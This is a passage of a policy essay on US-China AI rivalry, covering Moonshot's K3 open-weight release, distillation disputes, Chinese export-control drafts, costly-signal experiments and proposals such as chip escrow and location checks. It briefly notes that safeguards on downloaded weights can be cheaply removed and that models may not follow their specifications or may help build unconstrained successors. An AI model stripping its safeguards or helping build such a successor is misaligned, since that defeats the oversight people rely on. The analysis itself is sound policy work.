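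The testers turned off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, while K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting attacks. The comparison is therefore a better measure of what each developer can build than of what an ordinary criminal can use. A criminal might get more help from K3 than from a stronger model that refuses. The assessment was preliminary, and K3's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone.

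### Why give it away?

Moonshot's K3 came close to the best American models less than four years after the American chip controls of October 2022. White House officials accused Moonshot of training it on restricted Nvidia hardware. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power. Capacity in China could not make up the difference. If these accounts are right, K3 is much stronger evidence of a large gap in the controls than of Chinese developers' ability to do without American chips. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain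 long training runs.

The commercial explanation has the best support. Moonshot did not have enough chips to serve all its customers, so it lost fewer sales by letting other companies run K3 in their own data centres. The same kind of shortage could have reduced the sales Anthropic lost by holding Mythos back. Publicity was also valuable to Moonshot, which was reportedly seeking $2 billion from investors before a possible stock-market listing. By contrast, Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, had kept its best model private that spring.

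A bid for influence abroad could still explain why the Chinese government welcomed such releases. On 17 July President Xi told an AI conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that the wording about openness goes back to a 2017 plan, and that Xi next raised the need for security and control. Webster also suggests that the releases might earn China goodwill from people who build on its models, bring customers to Chinese cloud companies, and put pressure on American developers' high prices. But China would get these benefits even if Moonshot had thought only about its own business.

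K3 is harder to see as an attempt to make other countries dependent. A supplier that wanted to be able to cut users off would offer an online service, not files that keep working without the supplier. Users may come to rely on China for newer versions, but they can keep using the old one while they look for another supplier. This makes it more plausible that the release is a real offer to share technology, though Moonshot shared the finished model and not everything needed to make another.

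### Alarm in Washington, quiet use elsewhere

American officials worried about the spread of Chinese models overseas, and a debate began over whether to ban them, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026). A ban could stop American companies from hosting K3 but could not remove the copies abroad. On 24 July a group of companies published a letter urging the government not to impose sweeping restrictions on downloadable models. The number of signatories reportedly doubled to 50 within a day, with OpenAI and Google among them but not Anthropic or Amazon. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, had warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape", so OpenAI's signature did not mean that everyone at the company agreed.

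In November 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, said that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot release, "signals growing depth" in China's AI sector. CAISI treated the release as evidence of capability and made no claim about Chinese aims.

The British government helped to test K3, which shows concern about what the model could do but not hostility to its release. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest open-weight models as a fallback but warn that they are more exposed to politics than people commonly assume. Shivam (2026) says in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that businesses in India build on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, but this does not show what the Indian government thinks of China's motives.

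The UAE had to negotiate for its American chips, and its promises in return are on public record, but a ministry in Kenya or Indonesia can download K3 without signing anything or telling China. Use of Chinese models in Asia and Africa is therefore weak evidence of political alignment, and a government's silence about them is weak evidence of distrust.

### The dispute over copied answers

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects its answers, and adjusts its own model to produce similar ones. This costs far less than discovering by trial and error how to get good answers.

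Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation, and attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot. Both companies compete with the developers they accuse. Moonshot had told a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains in its K3 model came from architectural changes, not distillation.

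White House officials accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5. Because of the June shutdown, that model had been available for only about 18 days in total when K3 launched. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers to refine K3 late in its development, but could hardly have used them to build its basic abilities. It would have had much longer to copy from older Claude models.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weak cyber results. That would fit if Moonshot had trained K3 on the outputs of public versions of American models, which refuse to help with attacks. But a company that had less computing power, or that did little to train its model for hacking, might get the same results without distillation.

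The delays later in the year are better evidence. According to the Reuters report, improved safeguards against distillation slowed both Moonshot and Z.ai, and Moonshot turned to copying from Google's and Meta's models instead. If distillation had contributed little, blocking it should not have slowed them much. However, the sources are anonymous, and a developer that has fallen behind schedule may want to blame American obstruction.

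A downloaded copy of K3 works equally well whether Moonshot invented the techniques behind it or copied answers from American models, but the difference affects what a rival should expect next. If Moonshot depended heavily on those answers, K3 shows that Chinese companies can follow the leaders quickly and cheaply, but not that they could overtake them or keep up without access to their models. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, told VOA that measures against distillation would mainly slow updates to existing models, while losing rented chips would do more harm to the large training runs behind new flagship models.

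### Manus and the limits on what may leave

China has also restricted the transfer of AI technology to foreign companies. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, which makes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for users). Manus was founded in China and later moved to Singapore. In April 2026, China's state planning agency ordered Meta to undo the $2 billion deal, according to Mint's *Beijing meets Alibaba & ByteDance, mulls curbing overseas access*. In May, the government tightened its scrutiny of foreign deals involving Chinese technology and data.

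Three months after the order, Meta could download K3 like anyone else. Blocking the sale but not the download makes sense if Chinese officials care more about who controls the people and companies that can build the next model than about a particular model leaving the country. Blocking the sale also warned other founders that moving to Singapore would not put them beyond the Chinese government's reach.

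Officials then considered limits on models themselves. In the weeks before K3's launch, the commerce ministry discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced ones with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's export-control list. Companies would need a licence to send abroad the weights of a model that meets any one of three tests, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains:

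- It took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train. No released Chinese model is thought to have reached this level, and the largest used about a fifth as many.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, as K3 does.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use.

K3 would be exempt because its weights are already public. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. According to Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft would also ban some exports outright, including AI that is highly successful at writing and running malicious code. A successor to K3 with the cyber abilities of Mythos might fall under that ban.

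The commerce ministry said the controls would keep AI safe and under human control while encouraging open-source development, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Open releases would get automatic licences, and foreigners could still use Chinese models online without a licence. The United States had done almost the reverse. Its June order treated online use of Claude as an export, and its November rule dropped a separate control on weights. Each government was lenient about a method its own companies did not usually use to supply their best models, which was online access for China and releasing weights for the United States. China also promised quick approval for open releases, the method its companies usually used.

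The ministry's security rationale explains the draft's ban on malicious code better than it explains the inclusion of solar and biomedical technology. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), noted that China has a growing advantage in all these industries. An American official could reasonably suspect China of wanting to protect its lead, much as Chinese officials suspect the United States of wanting to protect its own.

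### Moonshot's choice or the state's

Webster argues that the Chinese government could have stopped Moonshot from publishing K3, so officials evidently did not consider the risk unacceptable. The release is useful evidence that officials do not object to open releases, but it barely helps distinguish support from tolerance. Suppose an observer initially thinks it equally likely that officials favour open releases, merely tolerate them, or object to them. If the chances of K3 appearing in the three cases are 90%, 80% and 10%, its release cuts the probability that they object from 33% to about 6%, while the probabilities that they favour or tolerate open releases rise to 50% and 44%.

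The variation in what companies release also suggests that these are business decisions. Alibaba kept its best model private, and DeepSeek and Moonshot published theirs soon afterwards. A government order to publish would have made Alibaba's choice difficult, and an order to keep models secret would have prevented the other two releases. Americans who see every Chinese release as a move by Beijing risk making the same mistake as Chinese analysts who assumed that Anthropic was acting for Washington.

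Releases after the October announcement reveal somewhat more about the state than earlier ones did. Companies had to register exports of the listed technologies immediately, even though the licence rules were still a draft. On 22 October Yuyuantantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. State media evidently wanted developers and foreign users to know that releases could continue. Colville asks whether automatic licences will be mere paperwork or a new means of control, and two approvals in the first week are too few to answer that.

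Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, has roughly 3 trillion parameters, which would put it over the draft's limit. Reuters' sources expect it in early 2027 or later. If the ministry held it back, outsiders might not find out, because the American chip rule and the safeguards against distillation would already explain the delay.

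## Experiments on costly signals and proposals for showing restraint

In the cases so far, several things usually changed at once, and officials rarely recorded what they believed about a rival's aims. An experimenter can change the cost of a signal while keeping everything else the same, then ask participants what they believe. The drawback is that participants are mostly ordinary citizens reading about imaginary countries.

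### Four kinds of cost and one threat

Quek tested the four types of costly signal on 1,707 American adults in December 2017, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each person to one type of cost and one of three amounts (0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant extremely costly). In the sunk-cost version, X had already paid the cost and could not recover it whatever it did next. In the reducible version, X would get the whole amount back if it carried out the threat. People then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

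| Type of cost | Average rating, no cost | Low cost | High cost | Change from no cost to high cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | +0.85 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | +0.46 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | +0.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | +1.84 |

High costs made the threat more believable for three of the four types. The exception was installment costs, where chance alone would produce a difference this large about 15% of the time. Quek suggests that people discount costs a sender has not yet incurred. Low costs helped only when they were reducible. For the other types, the ratings fell slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. This resembles Fearon's earlier suspicion that a half-hearted signal may reveal a sender unwilling to bear the cost of a full one.

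Reducible costs appear far more effective than the other types partly because their ratings started low. People should have found the four no-cost versions equally believable, but their ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap is wider than the difference a high cost made for any type except reducible costs. Because Quek assigned people at random, the wording probably affected their ratings as well as the cost. At the high cost level, reducible costs and tied hands were rated almost equally. The results are therefore better evidence that large costs help than that one type works best.

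### Legislators, game players and Khrushchev

Members of the public don't decide how their country answers a threat. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran a survey experiment with members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset. Sunk costs and tied hands both affected how resolved the legislators and the public thought a state was. This similarity makes Quek's American sample a more useful guide to what politicians might think.

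People may believe a signal without acting on it. In games Quek ran for an earlier study (2016), senders were more likely to pay a sunk cost when he had assigned them strong resolve, as the theory predicts. But receivers backed down equally often whether or not the sender had paid. The cost was 2 on the same ten-point scale, so it may have been too small to influence them.

Governments also seem to avoid sunk-cost signals, the purest kind of costly signal. Altman and Quek (2024) found almost no clear-cut cases. They argue that a state would rather spend the money improving its chances in a war or paying some of the war's costs in advance. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated military families from the US base at Guantánamo, and Soviet intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Quek counts both as reducible costs, because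 they would have made a war less painful for the United States. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, received the hospital report just before he proposed a peaceful settlement. He also learned that US forces were on higher alert and that an American journalist had let slip that the government was close to intervening in Cuba, so it is unclear how much the hospital report influenced him.

Reassuring a rival may be harder than threatening one, because the rival has to be convinced to expect something good rather than something bad. In *Quick on the Draw*, Kim (2022) found a "negativity bias" in a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, who took other states' aggressive acts as evidence of deep hostility. The experiment didn't test Chinese officials, but if they have the same bias, a chip ban will do more to persuade them that the United States wants to contain China than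 an equally informative sale can do to change their minds.

### Nuclear plants and former rebels

Uranium enrichment, like AI computing, is a dual-use technology, because the same plant can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs. In the conference paper *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty*, Fuhrmann (2015) asked how other governments decide which of the two a country wants. They might rely on costly signals or look at who leads the country. He was particularly interested in leaders who had once been rebels, since other governments might expect them to take risks and ignore rules.

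Fuhrmann could not observe what governments believed, so he studied military disputes, reasoning that a state is more likely to threaten or attack a country it suspects of wanting nuclear weapons. His data run from 1945 to 2000. He identified 31 countries that had at least one plant for enriching uranium or reprocessing plutonium, and left out any that had already openly tested a nuclear weapon. He paired each country with its neighbours and with the major powers, and recorded for each year whether the other state had started a dispute, anything from a verbal threat to a war.

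He looked at three signals. A leader who publicly promises to build a bomb risks sanctions or an attack, so the promise is a costly signal that other states should believe. A government that ratifies the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) must usually give up nuclear weapons and admit inspectors. A large nuclear power industry gives an enrichment plant an economic purpose, whereas a country with few reactors could import its fuel more cheaply.

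Simple comparisons fitted the theory. Countries were about twice as likely to face a dispute after promising to build a bomb. Disputes were about 40% less likely for members of the treaty and nearly 30% less likely for countries with large nuclear power industries. Countries led by former rebels, however, faced disputes three times as often as others. When Fuhrmann controlled for military strength, distance, trade, democracy, past conflict and other factors, none of the three signals had a statistically significant effect, while having a former rebel as leader raised the probability of a dispute by 67%.

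Fuhrmann concludes that costly signals may work less well than scholars assume, but his estimates are too imprecise to show that the signals failed. The 95% range for the treaty's effect runs from a 45% cut in the odds of a dispute to a 60% increase. For promises to build a bomb, it runs from a 21% cut to more than a doubling. The true effects could therefore be as large as the simple comparisons suggested.

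Disputes are also a rough measure of what governments believe. A government may be sure that its neighbour wants a bomb and still do nothing, for fear of giving it another reason to build one. Other research that Fuhrmann cites has found that former rebels are more aggressive in office, so other states may be responding to their conduct as well as their biography. He controlled for disputes that the country itself had started in the previous five years, but this deals with only part of the problem.

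A narrower test used attacks on nuclear plants that governments carried out or seriously considered. There were only 40 such cases outside the Second World War, and the original rules excluded 21 of them. The rebel effect became significant only after Fuhrmann changed the rules to include Israel's plans to bomb plants in Pakistan.

When he limited the main analysis to countries that were already rivals, the effect of a rebel leader was small and could have been due to chance. The leader's background may therefore matter least in rivalries like the one between the United States and China. In November 2026, Chinese analysts paid close attention to which American officials had written the rule on rented chips, but they were probably more interested in those officials' current policies than in their early careers.

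### What a threat cannot teach a chip seller

Participants in Quek's experiment knew exactly what X wanted, how much it had paid and that the money was its own. A rival that sees a chip ban has to guess the motive, and companies bear most of the loss. Quek's experiment and the Knesset experiments also measured belief in a state's resolve, whereas a government that licenses chips to a rival may want to show that it has no wish to harm it. Reducible costs would then have to work in reverse, so that the sender recovers its money by holding back instead of attacking. It is therefore uncertain whether their strong effect in Quek's experiment would carry over.

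A threat is also tested soon, when Z refuses to leave the territory and X either fights or does not. But a promise not to misuse AI would have to last for years while the sender became much stronger.

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to AI anyway. Patell and Guest point out that *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites Quek's four types. Patell and Guest consider an extreme case in which AI gives the United States a decisive advantage over every other state. A rival that expected this might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. They propose that the United States reduce this danger by showing restraint, which means not threatening other states' survival even if it easily could. They argue that this policy would benefit the United States because a preventive war would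 badly damage even the winner.

### Why a promise weakens as power grows

In Patell and Guest's model, the United States first signals restraint. A rival sees the signal and either attacks or waits. If it waits, the United States gains its decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. A public promise can restrain even an aggressive government, but only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from domination.

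The power-shift problem makes such a penalty hard to find. Other states normally punish a broken promise in later dealings, but they could do little to punish a country that had become more powerful than all of them. American voters might not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefited. A fine that looks enormous today might seem trivial if AI made the country vastly richer. Sunk and installment costs do not help in the model, because the government incurs them whether or not it keeps its word. In Quek's experiment, by contrast, a high sunk cost clearly made a threat more believable.

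The type-shift problem is that a restrained government may become aggressive, or lose an election to someone who is. Patell and Guest work out how much of this risk a rival would tolerate. Let c be what the rival loses by attacking now, V the larger loss it suffers if the United States later dominates it, and p the probability that a restrained government has turned aggressive by then. The rival loses nothing by waiting if the government stays restrained, and V if it does not, so its expected loss from waiting is

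(1 − p) × 0 + p × V = pV.

Attacking costs it c for certain. It therefore waits only if pV is no greater than c, or

p ≤ c ÷ V.

If the rival would lose 20 by attacking and 100 by being dominated, it will wait as long as p, the probability of domination, is at most 20%. If each presidential election has a 10% chance of producing an aggressive government, the chance that at least one does is 19% over two elections and 27% over three. The rival would therefore trust the promise for eight years but not for twelve.

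Patell and Guest apply this result to a case in which restrained and aggressive governments both send the signal. The result fits better when only a restrained government would send it, because the rival is then relying on the government's character. If both would send it, the rival is relying on a penalty large enough to restrain either one, so a change of government matters only if the new one values domination enough to accept the penalty.

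The rival is much easier to reassure if it doubts that AI will ever give the United States a decisive advantage. Suppose it thinks there is only a 25% chance of this. Its expected loss from waiting falls to a quarter of pV, and with the same numbers it will now wait unless p exceeds 80%. Patell and Guest consider this kind of uncertainty more realistic, and their case for restraint is strongest when it exists. If the rival saw an impressive new model, it could decide that the advantage was coming, which would undo some of the reassurance even if American intentions had not changed.

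### Measures the United States could take

Patell and Guest doubt that any one measure would be enough and suggest combining several. Regular diplomacy would help with type shift, because each new government could renew the assurances. The United States could also appoint military and political leaders with a record of restraint. Fuhrmann's results give this some support, since they suggest that other states notice who is in charge. But the support is weakest among rivals, which would most need the reassurance.

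Congress could demand a say before any first strike. Existing proposals would need rewriting, because one bill from 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. An attack by AI-designed weapons might be over in a day and involve no soldiers. Congress could also tighten its oversight of secret weapons programmes to reassure a rival about American intentions, but new rules for AI-designed weapons might alarm the rival by suggesting that America would soon have them.

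AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model specification, the document that describes how a model should behave. But training does not reliably make models follow such a document, and anyone who holds the weights can cheaply remove many of the safeguards. A well-behaved model might also make scientific discoveries that someone else turns into weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits.

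The more speculative ideas would restrict what the United States can do. It could build weapons that fire only in response to an attack, or arrange for its military data centres to lose power if it struck first. The second idea has a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. But a false alarm could disarm the United States, and a rival would have a reason to cause one.

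Of these proposals, Patell and Guest's escrow scheme involves chips most directly. The United States would keep a large number of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control, and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, that country could seize or destroy them. This is a reducible cost, because the United States can use the chips for as long as it keeps its promise. The arrangement could last indefinitely, whereas a cash deposit would have to be returned at some point, after which the United States would be free to attack. A very powerful United States might take the chips back by force, although the host could try to destroy them first.

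Choosing a host would be difficult. China would not trust Abu Dhabi to seize American chips, because the UAE has promised not to hedge between the two countries and has agreed to joint oversight with the United States. A host that China did trust would worry BIS, whose rules are meant to keep advanced chips out of places where China might get them.

### Grants that the sender can take back

The two problems Patell and Guest describe help sort the grants and limits in the earlier cases. A promise of future chips or continued model access depends on the next government, so it suffers from type shift, while a delivered chip or a published model does not. But a lasting grant also strengthens the rival, so a supplier usually prefers one it can withdraw, although the easier it is to withdraw, the less it reassures the recipient.

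Selling advanced chips to China could also lower the risk of a preventive attack by making a decisive American advantage less likely. Patell and Guest treat keeping a balance of capabilities, so that no country gains such an advantage, as a separate strategy from restraint, which means not exploiting an advantage a country already has. A rival that is reassured because it has enough chips of its own has therefore learned little about American intentions.

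A limit can reassure a rival more than a broad ban does if the rival can see what the limit is for and what would end it. The November 2026 exemption for recommender systems gave China some evidence that the United States did not want to stop all civilian computing. The evidence would be stronger if Congress wrote the exemption into law, because a later president would find it harder to remove. For model access, an American company could let Chinese organisations use a strong model, under supervision, to find flaws in their own software. The company could end this at any time, so the offer would be better evidence of its present attitude than of its future behaviour. Supervision would also expose those flaws to a company that the Chinese organisations suspect of serving the US government.

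### Who is reassured by a location check

Location checks seem to offer a way to sell chips abroad without losing track of them. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require chipmakers to verify where their exports are, rests on this idea. A server in a known place could send a chip a message and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Its owner could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but could not make it seem closer unless someone had copied the secret key that identifies it.

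A successful location check gives an American official evidence that nobody has smuggled the chip to another region. The official might then approve sales that would otherwise be too risky, which would benefit honest buyers. But the check does not show who is using the chip. A chip in Malaysia can be at its licensed location and still be training a model for a company in Shanghai, so the United States would need other evidence to enforce its rule on rented chips.

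If a foreign-designed chip reports to a foreign server, the reports could give the United States a map of China's computing power. A Chinese buyer may also fear that a later software update would let someone switch the chips off. China's internet regulator raised both possibilities in its inquiry into Nvidia's H20. An American assurance that the chips have no such function is weak evidence, because the United States would say the same if the chips had one.

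The check that makes the sale acceptable in Washington would also make it less reassuring to Beijing. If the check let the seller disable the chips, the next American government could have them shut off. The chips would then be more like access to Claude, which Anthropic shut off within hours in June 2026. Even a check that only reports location would help the United States decide whom to cut off from repairs and new chips.

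Engineers could reduce the alarm by building the location function so that nobody can update it, and by letting the buyer inspect the design. A third country could run the servers and report only violations. But inspection might reveal trade secrets or show smugglers how to defeat the check. Patell and Guest describe a similar conflict over AI models, where a state may want a rival to know what its models cannot do but not want to reveal how it builds them.

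The United States could also accept location checks on its own chips. This would be a more informative signal than imposing them on customers, since a government planning a secret data centre would have reason to refuse. But the checks would not be enough to show that no such data centre existed, because they can account only for registered chips. A rival worried about hidden chips would also want to inspect chip factories' production records and look for unexplained electricity use.
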